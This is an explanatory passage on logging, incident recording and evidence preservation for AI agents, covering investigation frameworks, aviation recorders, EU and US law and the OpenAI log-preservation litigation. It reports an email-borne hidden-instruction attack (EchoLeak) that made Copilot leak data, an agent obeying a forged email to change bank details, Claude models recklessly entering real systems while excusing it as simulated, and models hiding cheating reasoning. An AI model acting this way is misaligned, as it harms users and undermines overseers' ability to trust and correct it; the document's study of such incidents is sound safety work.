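Rules work less well for inferring bad intentions from the wording of a command. The 847 text rules in Felicia and colleagues' test had this weakness because they matched patterns that also occur in harmless code. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) instead used rules to check what had changed in an agent's environment. These checks caught some unsafe acts, such as leaking a document, that a model judging the session had rated safe.

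Simple rules therefore suit actions that are rare, have serious consequences and are visible to the harness, such as paying money, deleting files or changing who has access to a folder. They don't suit violations that look like everyday work, such as putting a confidential sentence in a routine email. A simple rule would detect only that the agent had sent an email, and recording every email in full would come close to keeping a full log.

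The choice of events matters more than the number of rules. A rule on payments would have fired on Thursday, but a rule on changes to stored bank details would have fired on Monday, when the agent saved the false account number and the forged email would still have been in the buffer. A household agent probably saves a new account number only a few times a year, so that rule would create few records, but someone would have had to think of it before the fraud.

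## What do investigators need that an incident record leaves out?

Even when a trigger works, the record it saves may show what the agent did but not why. Thursday's record would show that the agent paid the wrong account without asking first. To prevent another wrong payment, investigators have to find out why the agent accepted that account number, and the evidence may date from hours or days before the trigger fired.

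One argument for complete logs is that whoever designs an incident recorder has to guess which evidence will matter. An investigator with a full log can test one theory after another, even if each depends on a different part of the session. With a 50-step window, she can only test theories about those 50 steps, and she may draw the wrong conclusion. If she sees the agent open an invoice and then pay it, for example, she may blame the invoice even though the cause was an earlier step outside the window.

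A full log also shows how the agent behaves when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the agent paid three other new tradesmen on Thursday and asked the user about each one. It could evidently follow the rule, so something about the builder's payment was different. An incident-only recorder would have discarded the records of those three payments because they broke no rule.

An investigator can also use a full log to run experiments. She gives the same model the same text up to a chosen step, changes one detail and sees whether the model still makes the mistake. This is the most direct way to test a suspected cause, but it requires the exact text the model received rather than a summary.

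### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues built a framework for such investigations, borrowing from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from a pilot's error back to the organisation behind it. In their framework, system causes are in place before a session starts and include the training data, the training methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the harness. Contextual causes belong to the particular job, such as an unclear request, a faulty tool or a web page containing hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handles information. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, make a bad choice or carry out a good choice badly. The term "cognitive" describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't imply that it has a human-like mind.

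One incident can have causes of all three kinds. In the wrong-payment case, the harness let the contents of an email change the agent's memory, a fraudster sent a forged email, and the agent treated a stranger's message as an instruction. Each cause would need a different repair, made by different people.

Ezell and colleagues then match each kind of evidence to the causes it can help to identify. The table condenses their list.

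| Evidence | System causes | Contextual causes | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, harness logs, design documents, history of changes | Yes | No | No |
| User's requests, outside material such as emails, details of the tools | No | Yes | No |
| Agent's reasoning, replies and actions, with times and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact settings and access to the model, mainly for reruns | Yes | Yes | Yes |

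On this scheme, the agent's reasoning and actions are the most widely useful part of a log, so a recorder that omits the reasoning for privacy loses much of the log's value to investigators. The "no" for outside material under cognitive errors seems too strict, though, because nobody can show that an agent misread an email without knowing what the email said.

They advise developers and deployers to store the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of the harness's components by default. The storage period would be limited, but could be extended if an investigation needs more time. They suggest longer storage where incidents are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent can buy things or helps with financial decisions. The incident report that leaves the company can contain a redacted version of these records.

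Some causes of incidents don't appear in even a complete session log. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. OpenAI thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have caused the problem in combination. A user's log would show the flattery but not the changes. A thousand short incident records with version numbers would probably be more useful for tracing such a fault than one complete log, because they would show which update the complaints followed.

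Ezell and colleagues also don't test their framework by comparing investigators who have full logs with investigators who have short ones. They reason from the kinds of failure that agents have shown, which establishes that the extra evidence could matter but not how often it does.

### EchoLeak

Their main case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs, a security group, found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it.

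The public advisories described what happened but not why the model followed the hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's defences had failed to block the instructions or stop the data from leaving, but not whether the model had treated the hidden text as a trusted request or had identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. The first fault would suggest marking the source of each piece of text more clearly, while the second would suggest changing how the model responds to text it has identified as malicious. To determine which fault occurred and check whether Microsoft's repair was adequate, they wanted the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the model's reasoning and the history of changes to the defences.

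EchoLeak is a stronger argument for giving investigators access to the system than for storing customers' sessions. The researchers found it by attacking Copilot themselves. Anyone with the email they used and the right version of Copilot could repeat the attack on a mailbox of made-up messages and log every step without recording anyone's real emails.

The same method might work for the wrong payment. If Monday's forged email is still in the inbox, the agent's maker could put a copy in a test mailbox and see whether the agent saves the false account number. But the test would omit whatever else the agent had read that day. A model can also respond differently to the same text on different runs, so the maker would have to repeat the test many times. And somebody must first identify the email, which requires either a log or a reference in the agent's memory.

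### Evidence that may not last

Attackers have reason to hide what they did. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that manipulated text may exist only before or during an agent's run. For example, a fraudster could put hidden instructions on a web page and remove them a few hours later. The researchers therefore want a tamper-proof copy of the agent's full context, meaning all the text available to the model, at every stage of the incident.

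They also ask for records of memory, delegation and messages between agents, which Ezell and colleagues do not. Delegation matters because the agent that causes the harm may be several steps removed from the person who asked for the work. Suppose the property company's bookkeeper asks her agent to clear the month's invoices, and it passes some to a second agent, which uses a payment tool under the company's login. If a payment is wrong and the record shows only that the company's login made it, nobody can tell whether the mistake lay in her request, the message between the agents, the second agent or the tool. The fault might even have come from the combination, with each part working as its designer intended.

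For similar reasons, they would record both how much freedom the agent had by design and how much it used. A company might require a person to approve every payment, but the investigator also needs to know whether somebody approved this one. The approval could have come long before the payment, so a record covering only a short window could miss it.

The list is extensive, but it is expert opinion. The two editors who compiled it didn't test which items would have solved a real case. It also doesn't establish how long a window should be, so a designer choosing between 50 steps and 5,000 has no research to rely on.

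Both groups acknowledge that privacy limits their proposals. Ezell and colleagues accept that privacy laws and confidentiality agreements can prevent companies from keeping some logs or sharing them with outsiders. Pustozerova and colleagues write that nobody has yet studied in depth the trade-off between data minimisation and a log's value as evidence. They also warn that someone might attack a company just to force it to disclose secrets in the resulting incident report.

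The proposed remedies mostly apply to information that leaves the company. They include redaction and replacing narrative with standard categories broad enough that a rare combination doesn't identify anyone. These measures protect the tenant from readers of the report, but they don't address her main objection, which is to the copy of her letter in the company's own log.

### What each record would explain about the payment

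The table lists questions an investigator might ask about the wrong payment and the smallest record usually needed to answer each. It assumes a window of 50 steps up to the payment and ten after it, with only the new text from each step.

| Question | Smallest record that would usually answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the agent pay, to whom, and with whose permission? | The window and its attached fields |
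| Why didn't it ask first? | The window, if the reasoning mentions that the payee was already in memory |
| Did the invoice show a different account number? | The window, if the agent opened the invoice during it |
| Did the agent notice its mistake? | The ten steps after the payment |
| What had the user asked for at the start of the afternoon? | Thursday's full log |
| Had the agent asked her about other new payees? | Thursday's full log |
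| Had the rule about new payees dropped out of the text the model received? | Thursday's full log |
| Where did the false account number come from? | The source of the memory entry, recorded on Monday |
| Did the same email change anything else in memory? | A list of Monday's memory changes and their sources |
| Why did the agent trust the email? | Monday's full log, or repeated tests with the original email |
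| Why could an email change a stored payee at all? | The maker's design documents |

Investigators can use the window to answer the questions about Thursday's act reasonably well, but it can't show them what the user wanted, because she gave her instructions three hours earlier. The recorder could easily close this gap by attaching her instructions, the rules in force and any approvals to every incident record, however old they are. They would usually take up a page or two, and she wrote most of the text herself.

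It is harder to check whether the rule was lost. In a long session, the harness may replace older text with a summary so that everything still fits into the model's input, which is called compaction. If the summary omitted the rule about new payees, the agent would have broken a rule that was no longer in its input. An investigator could discover this by comparing the text before and after compaction, but in a session of 1,200 steps, compaction might have happened hundreds of steps before the payment. A recorder could save each summary along with the text it replaced, but that would mean saving most of the session.

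A complete log of Thursday would be no better than the window for tracing the source of the account number, because both depend on the reference stored on Monday. Sidhu and colleagues warn that existing memory systems for agents may not support tracing well enough for an investigation. Even with the reference, the investigator wouldn't have the agent's reasoning from Monday, which only that day's full log would contain. That reasoning might show whether the agent had noticed anything odd about the message.

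In the office version of the case, some of the causes would be human decisions. Sidhu and colleagues want organisations to keep records of decisions about design changes, safeguards, approvals and oversight, as well as technical logs. Someone at the property company decided that the agent could pay invoices without a second person's approval. The minutes of the meeting where this was decided might help investigators more than a record of another thousand steps of agent activity, and they contain no information about the tenants.

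A window, the user's instructions and the source of each memory entry would explain most of this incident. The main gap would be why the agent believed the email, which is what the maker most needs to know to fix the model.

### What the Claude investigations needed

Anthropic's investigation of the four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests is a rare public example of what investigators can do with complete logs. It also shows that stored logs may go unread. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests, some of them in real time, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of test transcripts. As a result, the transcript of the January incident was stored for about seven months before anyone reviewed it.

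After OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic something specific to look for, Anthropic identified the first three incidents in a day, from 23 to 24 July. It missed the fourth because the AI agent running the search overlooked a set of transcripts.

Explaining the incidents took longer, and the explanation changed. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the models' tendency to act as their developers intend). In their written reasoning, the models mostly treated the systems they reached as part of the exercise. The newest of the three models stopped once it recognised that its target was real, which Anthropic found cautiously encouraging.

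By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

The investigators needed almost everything in the transcripts to reach this view. In one experiment, they showed each tool result from the Mythos 5 run, without the surrounding text, to separate copies of the same model. The copies rated 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the evidence, but the earlier part of the run influenced how it interpreted that evidence.

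The investigators also stopped the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after settling on a harmful plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. This fell to nearly zero after the first compaction, then rose to about 40% after the second. The wording of the questions affected the answers, so the overall pattern is more informative than the exact percentages.

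In another set of reruns, the model got a reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. An investigator could have suspected from the original transcript alone that the model's own previous actions were making it continue, but the reruns made it possible to measure that effect.

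Reruns also undermined the encouraging finding from July. When Anthropic restarted the newest model from the point where it had stopped, the model stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. Anthropic notes that a small chance of stopping at each point might still add up over a long run. But the original log recorded only one outcome, apparently an unusual one.

A 50-step window would have missed the key step in two of these three cases. Mythos 5 chose its plan at actions 60 to 69 and carried it out from about action 1,395. A recorder triggered at that point would have saved nothing from the first 1,300 actions, so it would have missed the decision. The newest model concluded at action 628 that it was in a replica of the internet and began entering other organisations' systems at action 772, so the window would have missed that conclusion by about 90 actions. A third model,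 Opus 4.7, mistook a real company for its target and attacked it within about 20 actions, so the window would have captured the mistake. An earlier trigger would have helped in the first two cases if it had detected the danger.

Complete transcripts weren't enough to find the causes in training, so Anthropic examined its training records and compared different versions of its models. Even a customer's complete logs would not contain this evidence. About 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes contained reasoning that excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that the setting was simulated. Anthropic found no single root cause, but it concluded that leaving out certain exercises meant to teach the model appropriate boundaries had probably contributed.

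Logged reasoning may also be misleading. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. Anthropic tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning for this reason, but found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs. An investigator therefore needs records of both what the agent wrote and what it did, so that she can compare them.

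Anthropic already had the three transcripts in July, but the findings changed by September because of more time, more experiments and access to the models. That supports keeping complete logs, since short windows would have ruled out most of the experiments. An organisation without access to the model would get much less from the same logs. The property company, for example, couldn't look inside a model or its training records, or rerun a version that the provider had withdrawn.

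Anthropic was also investigating itself. It has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation organisation, investigate separately, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Without that access, METR might have had to accept Anthropic's judgement about which transcripts were relevant.

### From two hours of cockpit sound to 25

A cockpit voice recorder captures radio calls, conversation and other sounds on the flight deck in a continuous loop, recording over the oldest audio. The first ones in the United States, in 1966, kept 30 minutes, and the requirement later rose to two hours. The Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raises it to 25 hours for newly built aircraft that must carry a recorder. Europe has required 25 hours on large aircraft built since 2021.

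A two-hour cockpit voice recording was usually enough for a crash, because a crash cuts the power and stops the recorder. After a near miss, the aircraft keeps flying and the recorder keeps overwriting old audio unless someone switches it off. In July 2017, an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. It descended to 100 feet and passed over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious this was, the recorder had overwritten the audio of the approach.

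The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, still identified several serious safety issues. But it lacked direct evidence of how the crew had made decisions, worked together and perceived their surroundings. The recording would also have helped it judge their workload and tiredness. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the NTSB was missing evidence of cognitive errors.

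In 2018 the NTSB listed 14events since 2003 in which recorders had been overwritten, and by January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more investigations hampered by overwriting. These figures show how often investigators lost evidence, but not how often that evidence would have changed their conclusions. The FAA's case for the rule is also a prediction, that more recorded sound may lead to better safety recommendations. The FAA dropped time savings from its original list of benefits because they were too uncertain.

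Cost was a minor issue for new aircraft, since a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one. Privacy drew more opposition, and commenters raised concerns about it in 37 of the 114 submissions the FAA received. Pilots and their unions feared leaks, discipline, lawsuits and prosecution. Some objected that a 25-hour loop would expose unrelated conversations from earlier flights. Others thought crews would begin to censor themselves, which could be dangerous in a job that depends on speaking up.

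The FAA kept the 25-hour recording length and relied on limits on how recordings can be used. Its regulations already prohibit it from using them to impose civil penalties or act against a pilot's licence, and they protect recordings that someone supplies voluntarily. The agency also said nobody had reported it misusing a recording or passing one to unauthorised people.

Those limits apply to the FAA, not to the airline. The FAA has no control over what an owner does with a recorder after getting it back, and it told pilots to raise such concerns with the operators. For the bookkeeper, this is the most important part of the arrangement, because her employer would hold her agent's log from the start. A regulator's promise not to punish her would give her little protection. She would need a rule that stops the company from using accident logs to assess her work.

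The 25-hour figure doesn't suit agents either. It works for aircraft because airlines often learn of a near miss within a day, when the aircraft has made only a few more flights. A 25-hour loop saved at the time of Thursday's payment would have begun on Wednesday afternoon and missed the forged email, which arrived two days earlier.

### The seconds before a car crash

Car crash recorders cover much shorter periods. In December 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, issued a rule that extends their pre-crash data from five seconds to 20 and raises the sampling rate from twice to ten times a second. The rule is meant to capture the start of a driver's attempt to avoid the crash, which may come more than five seconds before the impact. Because it covers newly built cars, it will take years to learn whether the extra 15 seconds change investigators' findings.

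The European Union limits identification instead. Its 2019 vehicle safety regulation requires new cars to have recorders that drivers can't switch off. The recorders must work as a closed loop and may not store the part of the vehicle's identification number that singles out one car, or anything else that would identify the owner. National authorities may receive the data only for accident research and analysis.

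An agent's maker could learn from similar anonymous records. If many showed payments to false accounts after the same software update, the maker would know to investigate that update. The records would be less useful to the woman who lost her money, because she has to show her bank what happened to her own payment.

The American extension increases the number of pre-crash readings about twentyfold, but each reading is a number, such as the car's speed. The recorder captures no conversation, so a longer window reveals far less about the people in the car than 23 more hours of cockpit sound would about a crew. An AI agent's recorder could similarly keep the text of the agent's last few minutes, and keep a bare index of its actions and memory sources for much longer.

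## What does the law require to be logged, reported and preserved?

No general law requires AI agents to keep logs. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep them, but an agent that sorts email and pays bills isn't high-risk. But after an accident, courts can order people to keep whatever records exist and hand them over.

### Which agents the AI Act covers

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use, so the high-risk rules can cover an agent in one job but not in another. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as ranking job applicants, monitoring staff, assessing creditworthiness and identifying people by their faces. An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on machinery and medical devices.

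The woman whose agent paid the fraudster has no duties under the Act, because its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. The property company is a deployer, but bookkeeping isn't on the list of high-risk uses. If the company told the same agent to check whether applicants for a flat could afford the rent, the agent would probably be assessing creditworthiness, which is on the list. If the agent's maker hadn't sold it for that purpose, Article 25 would also give the company the duties of a provider, which are much heavier than a deployer's.

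An incident-only recorder could itself be high-risk, because Annex III includes AI systems meant to monitor and evaluate people's behaviour at work. A classifier that scores everything the bookkeeper asks her agent to do and sends the results to her manager might fit that description, though a fixed rule that compares payments with the bank's history probably would not. If the recorder were high-risk, the company would have to keep logs of it as well.

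The logging duty in Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet. It starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the duty to these dates.

### Events, not transcripts

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record "events" automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and deployer monitor its operation. The article doesn't mention prompts, reasoning or complete outputs. As Pustozerova and colleagues point out, it doesn't prescribe fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation either.

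A list of the agent's actions, with times, software versions and the source of each memory entry, would arguably meet the logging requirement. A recorder that kept nothing from ordinary sessions probably wouldn't, because it is hard to monitor a system's normal operation without some record of it, though a designer could argue that only incidents are relevant to risk.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as cameras that search a crowd for wanted people. Article 12(3) requires the log to show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. This is close to an incident-only record, because the log must record the time of every session but needs to contain a face only if the system matched it to someone. It has the usual weakness of a triggered record. If the system fails to recognise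 a wanted person, the minimum log contains no picture to show why.

A high-risk agent could follow the same pattern. For example, an agent that screens tenants could log times and versions for every session, but keep the documents it relied on only when it rejected someone. That would help a rejected applicant challenge the decision, but not help a landlord find out why the agent had accepted a fraudster.

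Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, but each duty covers only the logs under that party's control. If the records stay on an office laptop and the agent's provider can't open them, the duty would fall mainly on the deployer, the company that uses the agent.

Both articles allow exceptions where other law provides otherwise, "in particular" data protection law. So the six-month rule doesn't simply override data minimisation. A regulator could probably still tell a company to remove tenants' medical details from a log after a week. But if a company used the exception to delete the whole log after a week, the six-month minimum would have almost no effect.

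An international standard on logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, is meant to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. The standards bodies circulated a draft in 2025. Following the finished standard would create a legal presumption of compliance only after the European Commission published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Without that reference, designers have to interpret the word "events" themselves.

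### Reporting incidents to an authority

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses don't count as serious incidents. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately.

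The harm may be indirect. In draft guidance from September 2025, the Commission gave the example of a system that misreads a medical image, leading a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. This matters for agents because the harm they cause often passes through a bank, a website or another person. Still, the theft of €4,200 would hardly count as serious harm to property, so even a high-risk agent's provider wouldn't have to report it. Most incident records would never lead to a report, because a record is triggered by a broken rule, while the duty to report under Article 73 depends on the harm.

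Pustozerova and colleagues note that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, well before the logging duties start. In theory, a provider might have to report an incident that the law doesn't yet require its system to record, but there may be few such cases because the Omnibus appears to have also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Where one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as with many well-known agents, the report goes to the Commission's AI Office rather than a national authority.

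Makers of the most capable models have a separate duty that doesn't depend on how customers use the models. Under Commitment 9 of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code agree to track serious incidents, report the chain of events and what they know of the causes, and keep the documentation for at least five years. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the code recognises that a company can't reconstruct an incident purely in retrospect. If a bill-paying agent contributed to someone's death, the model's maker might have to report the incident even though the agent wasn't high-risk.

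California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning the largest and most capable AI models. Its "critical safety incidents" include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The law can require a report of such deception before anyone is harmed. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts the same definition. Neither law requires developers to log customers' sessions, although a developer could hardly detect a deceptive model without reading some record of what it does.

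The GDPR contains the reporting duty most likely to affect an ordinary agent. If the property company's agent sent a tenant's medical details to a contractor, that would be a personal data breach. Article 33 requires the company to notify the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Even if it doesn't have to notify, the company must document the facts of the breach, its effects and the company's response.

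| Rule | Who reports | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incidents | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| General-purpose AI code | Signatory that makes a model with systemic risk | Serious incidents, including serious security breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
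| RAISE Act | Frontier developer | The same | 72 hours |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Any controller | Personal data breaches, unless risk is unlikely | 72 hours |

A short incident record would usually be enough to start any of these reports, and Article 73 allows an incomplete first report. Finding the cause takes longer, and the rest of the evidence may have been deleted by then.

### Keeping evidence after an accident

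Once a provider has reported a serious incident, Article 73(6) requires it to investigate and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. If the maker of a high-risk agent discovers that emails can change stored account details, it should fix this quickly, but it should first save a copy of the old harness, instructions and model settings so that others can reproduce the fault. These files contain little or no personal data, so data minimisation is no reason to delete them. The agent's memory is different because it may contain many details about other people.

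The GDPR's exception for legal claims helps a company that wants to keep data, but Article 18 can require it to. If the company no longer needs data about the builder but he needs them for a claim, he can make it keep them. The company may then store the data, but may use them in other ways only with his consent, for legal claims or for a few other purposes. He could use this right to preserve the forged invoice that carries his name. The right covers only data about him, and he has to ask before they are deleted. If the company deletes data after 60 days, he might ask too late.

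European courts also have to consider data minimisation when they order a company to hand over records. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), a Swedish builder sued a client for payment, and the client asked for the electronic register of workers' hours on the site, which was kept mainly for tax inspections. The CJEU held that a court could order the register's disclosure as evidence, but had to weigh the workers' interests and consider whether less data would be enough, for example a version without names. A court could likewise order disclosure of an agent log kept for security in a dispute over rent, subject to the same checks.

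American law puts more emphasis on what a company must not destroy. The duty to preserve records begins when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, often well before anyone files one. From then on, the company must suspend routine deletion of relevant records, which lawyers call a litigation hold. If the builder's lawyer wrote to the property company, the company would have to stop the incident record from expiring and keep the forged email, the memory entry and the payment approvals. It wouldn't normally have to keep every session of every agent, because the duty only requires reasonable steps.

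Rule 37(e) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* sets the penalties in federal courts when electronic evidence is lost. It applies if a party should have kept the information, didn't take reasonable steps to do so, and can't restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm. The judge may impose the harshest measures, such as telling the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable or deciding the case against the party, only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

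Automatic deletion doesn't excuse the loss of records once there is a duty to preserve them. Google's internal chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless employees changed a setting, and Google left that choice to employees during its litigation with Epic Games, a video-game company. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google hadn't taken reasonable steps to preserve the chats, and the jury was allowed to infer that the deleted messages would have hurt Google's case. An agent recorder that deletes records after 90 days therefore needs a way to pause deletion for particular records.

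### The new Product Liability Directive

A new EU product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation from an agent's maker without proving negligence. They must still prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the damage, which is difficult when the maker has most of the evidence.

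The directive therefore allows a claimant who has made a plausible case to ask the court to order the maker to disclose evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and consider confidentiality and other people's interests. If the maker doesn't disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, the court presumes the product was defective, but the maker can try to rebut the presumption.

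The maker can also ask the court to order the claimant to disclose evidence. A user who keeps full-session logs to protect herself might therefore have to show some of them, including material about her family, to the company she is suing.

The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity. This might help someone harmed by an agent whose behaviour nobody can reproduce. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have let courts order companies to preserve evidence about high-risk AI systems, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

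The directive probably wouldn't help with the wrong payment. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that aren't used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, and a transfer to a fraudster would normally be one. If the agent had wiped the family photographs from the woman's laptop, she could have a claim. The property company couldn't sue under the directive, because only individuals can.

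Claims generally expire ten years after the product went on sale, with a longer limit for some injuries that appear late. A maker could reasonably cite this as a reason to keep design documents and old software versions for ten years, but keeping customers' letters that long would be far harder to justify, because most of them will never matter to a claim.

### ChatGPT conversations as evidence

Stored conversations can become evidence in a case that doesn't involve the people who wrote them. On 27 December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, alleging that OpenAI had copied millions of the newspaper's articles. Other publishers brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which record its conversations, to show how often it reproduced their work.

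The News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers in the case, say the Times told OpenAI in January 2024 to preserve the chatbot's outputs. OpenAI kept most consumer conversations but continued to delete those that users had erased or started as temporary chats. In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop these deletions. OpenAI replied that it had no existing technology for preserving only the conversations that referred to their articles.

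On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), ordered OpenAI to preserve all output log data that it would otherwise delete "on a going forward basis". The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI argued in its objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users and that no evidence justified such a broad order. Wang had already declined on 16 May to reconsider it. At a hearing on 27 May, she said that the order wasn't permanent and the data wouldn't become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. He thought it a "permissible inference" that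 some users would delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported.

*How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025) explains that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT. It also covered most customers of OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software calls its models. An agent built on the API could therefore have sent its user's emails into the preserved store, even though neither the user nor the people who wrote to her had any connection with the lawsuit. The order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. OpenAI never stored those API customers' inputs and outputs, so it had none to preserve.

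OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The company agreed to keep what it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to continue preserving the logs of accounts linked to websites that the publishers had identified, wherever the users were. This hold is much narrower and resembles a trigger, since it depends on which account produced the conversation.

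### Twenty million conversations, then 88 million more

The publishers also wanted to read the logs, which is more intrusive than having them preserved. They asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million of the tens of billions it held, and the publishers accepted. In October 2025, according to the National Law Review, OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. Wang rejected this and ordered the company to hand over the whole sample with identifying details removed.

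OpenAI (2025) argued in its appeal to Stein that disclosure on this scale broke the rule that evidence requests be proportionate. Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. He accepted that conversations without copied articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence, for example because they show what people usually do with ChatGPT. He thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and court-ordered confidentiality protected users enough.

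Those details were difficult to remove. According to the News Plaintiffs, the version that OpenAI produced on 15 December 2025 contained more than 19 billion redactions, made with an AI tool. Wang called that version unusable, and OpenAI supplied one with fewer redactions on 22 January. An incident recorder that redacts automatically could also remove too much, though on a smaller scale, and nobody could correct the error once the recorder had deleted the original text.

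In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two further collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI copyright cases, quotes the order, which required the two sides to agree on how to protect users' privacy. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), the logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. The News Plaintiffs say that the 78 million were copies that OpenAI had already made and stripped of identifying details. Copies of a log can remain after the original is deleted, and a court can demand them too.

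On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them, and went on deleting after Wang's order. They say OpenAI had to replace more than a million of the 20 million sampled conversations because it had deleted the original ones. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it had no tools for searching its logs when it did. They want the court to find that the logs would have shown substantial copying, tell the jury so, and bar OpenAI from relying on the sample.

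These are the publishers' allegations. OpenAI opposed the motion in August and accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI's chronology, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, runs to 30 October and lists no ruling on the motion, though the company may have left out an unfavourable one. The court had not ruled on the main question, whether training on the articles was fair use, as of 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

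The order was so broad partly because OpenAI said it couldn't pick out the relevant conversations. A company that can find every session in which an agent paid a particular builder can offer to preserve only those, so it has a stronger argument for a narrow order than a company with one large, unsorted store of transcripts. An index of actions can therefore help keep the other tenants' letters out of an order, even though it is an additional record.

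### Is never recording treated like deleting?

Courts generally treat a record that never existed differently from one that somebody destroyed. Rule 37(e) lets courts penalise a party for losing information it should have kept, but American law imposes no general duty to create evidence for a future opponent. That is why the OpenAI order didn't cover zero-data-retention customers. Under the Product Liability Directive, a maker has to disclose evidence at its disposal. It may have to compile or sort existing data into a new document, but it can't disclose a session it never logged.

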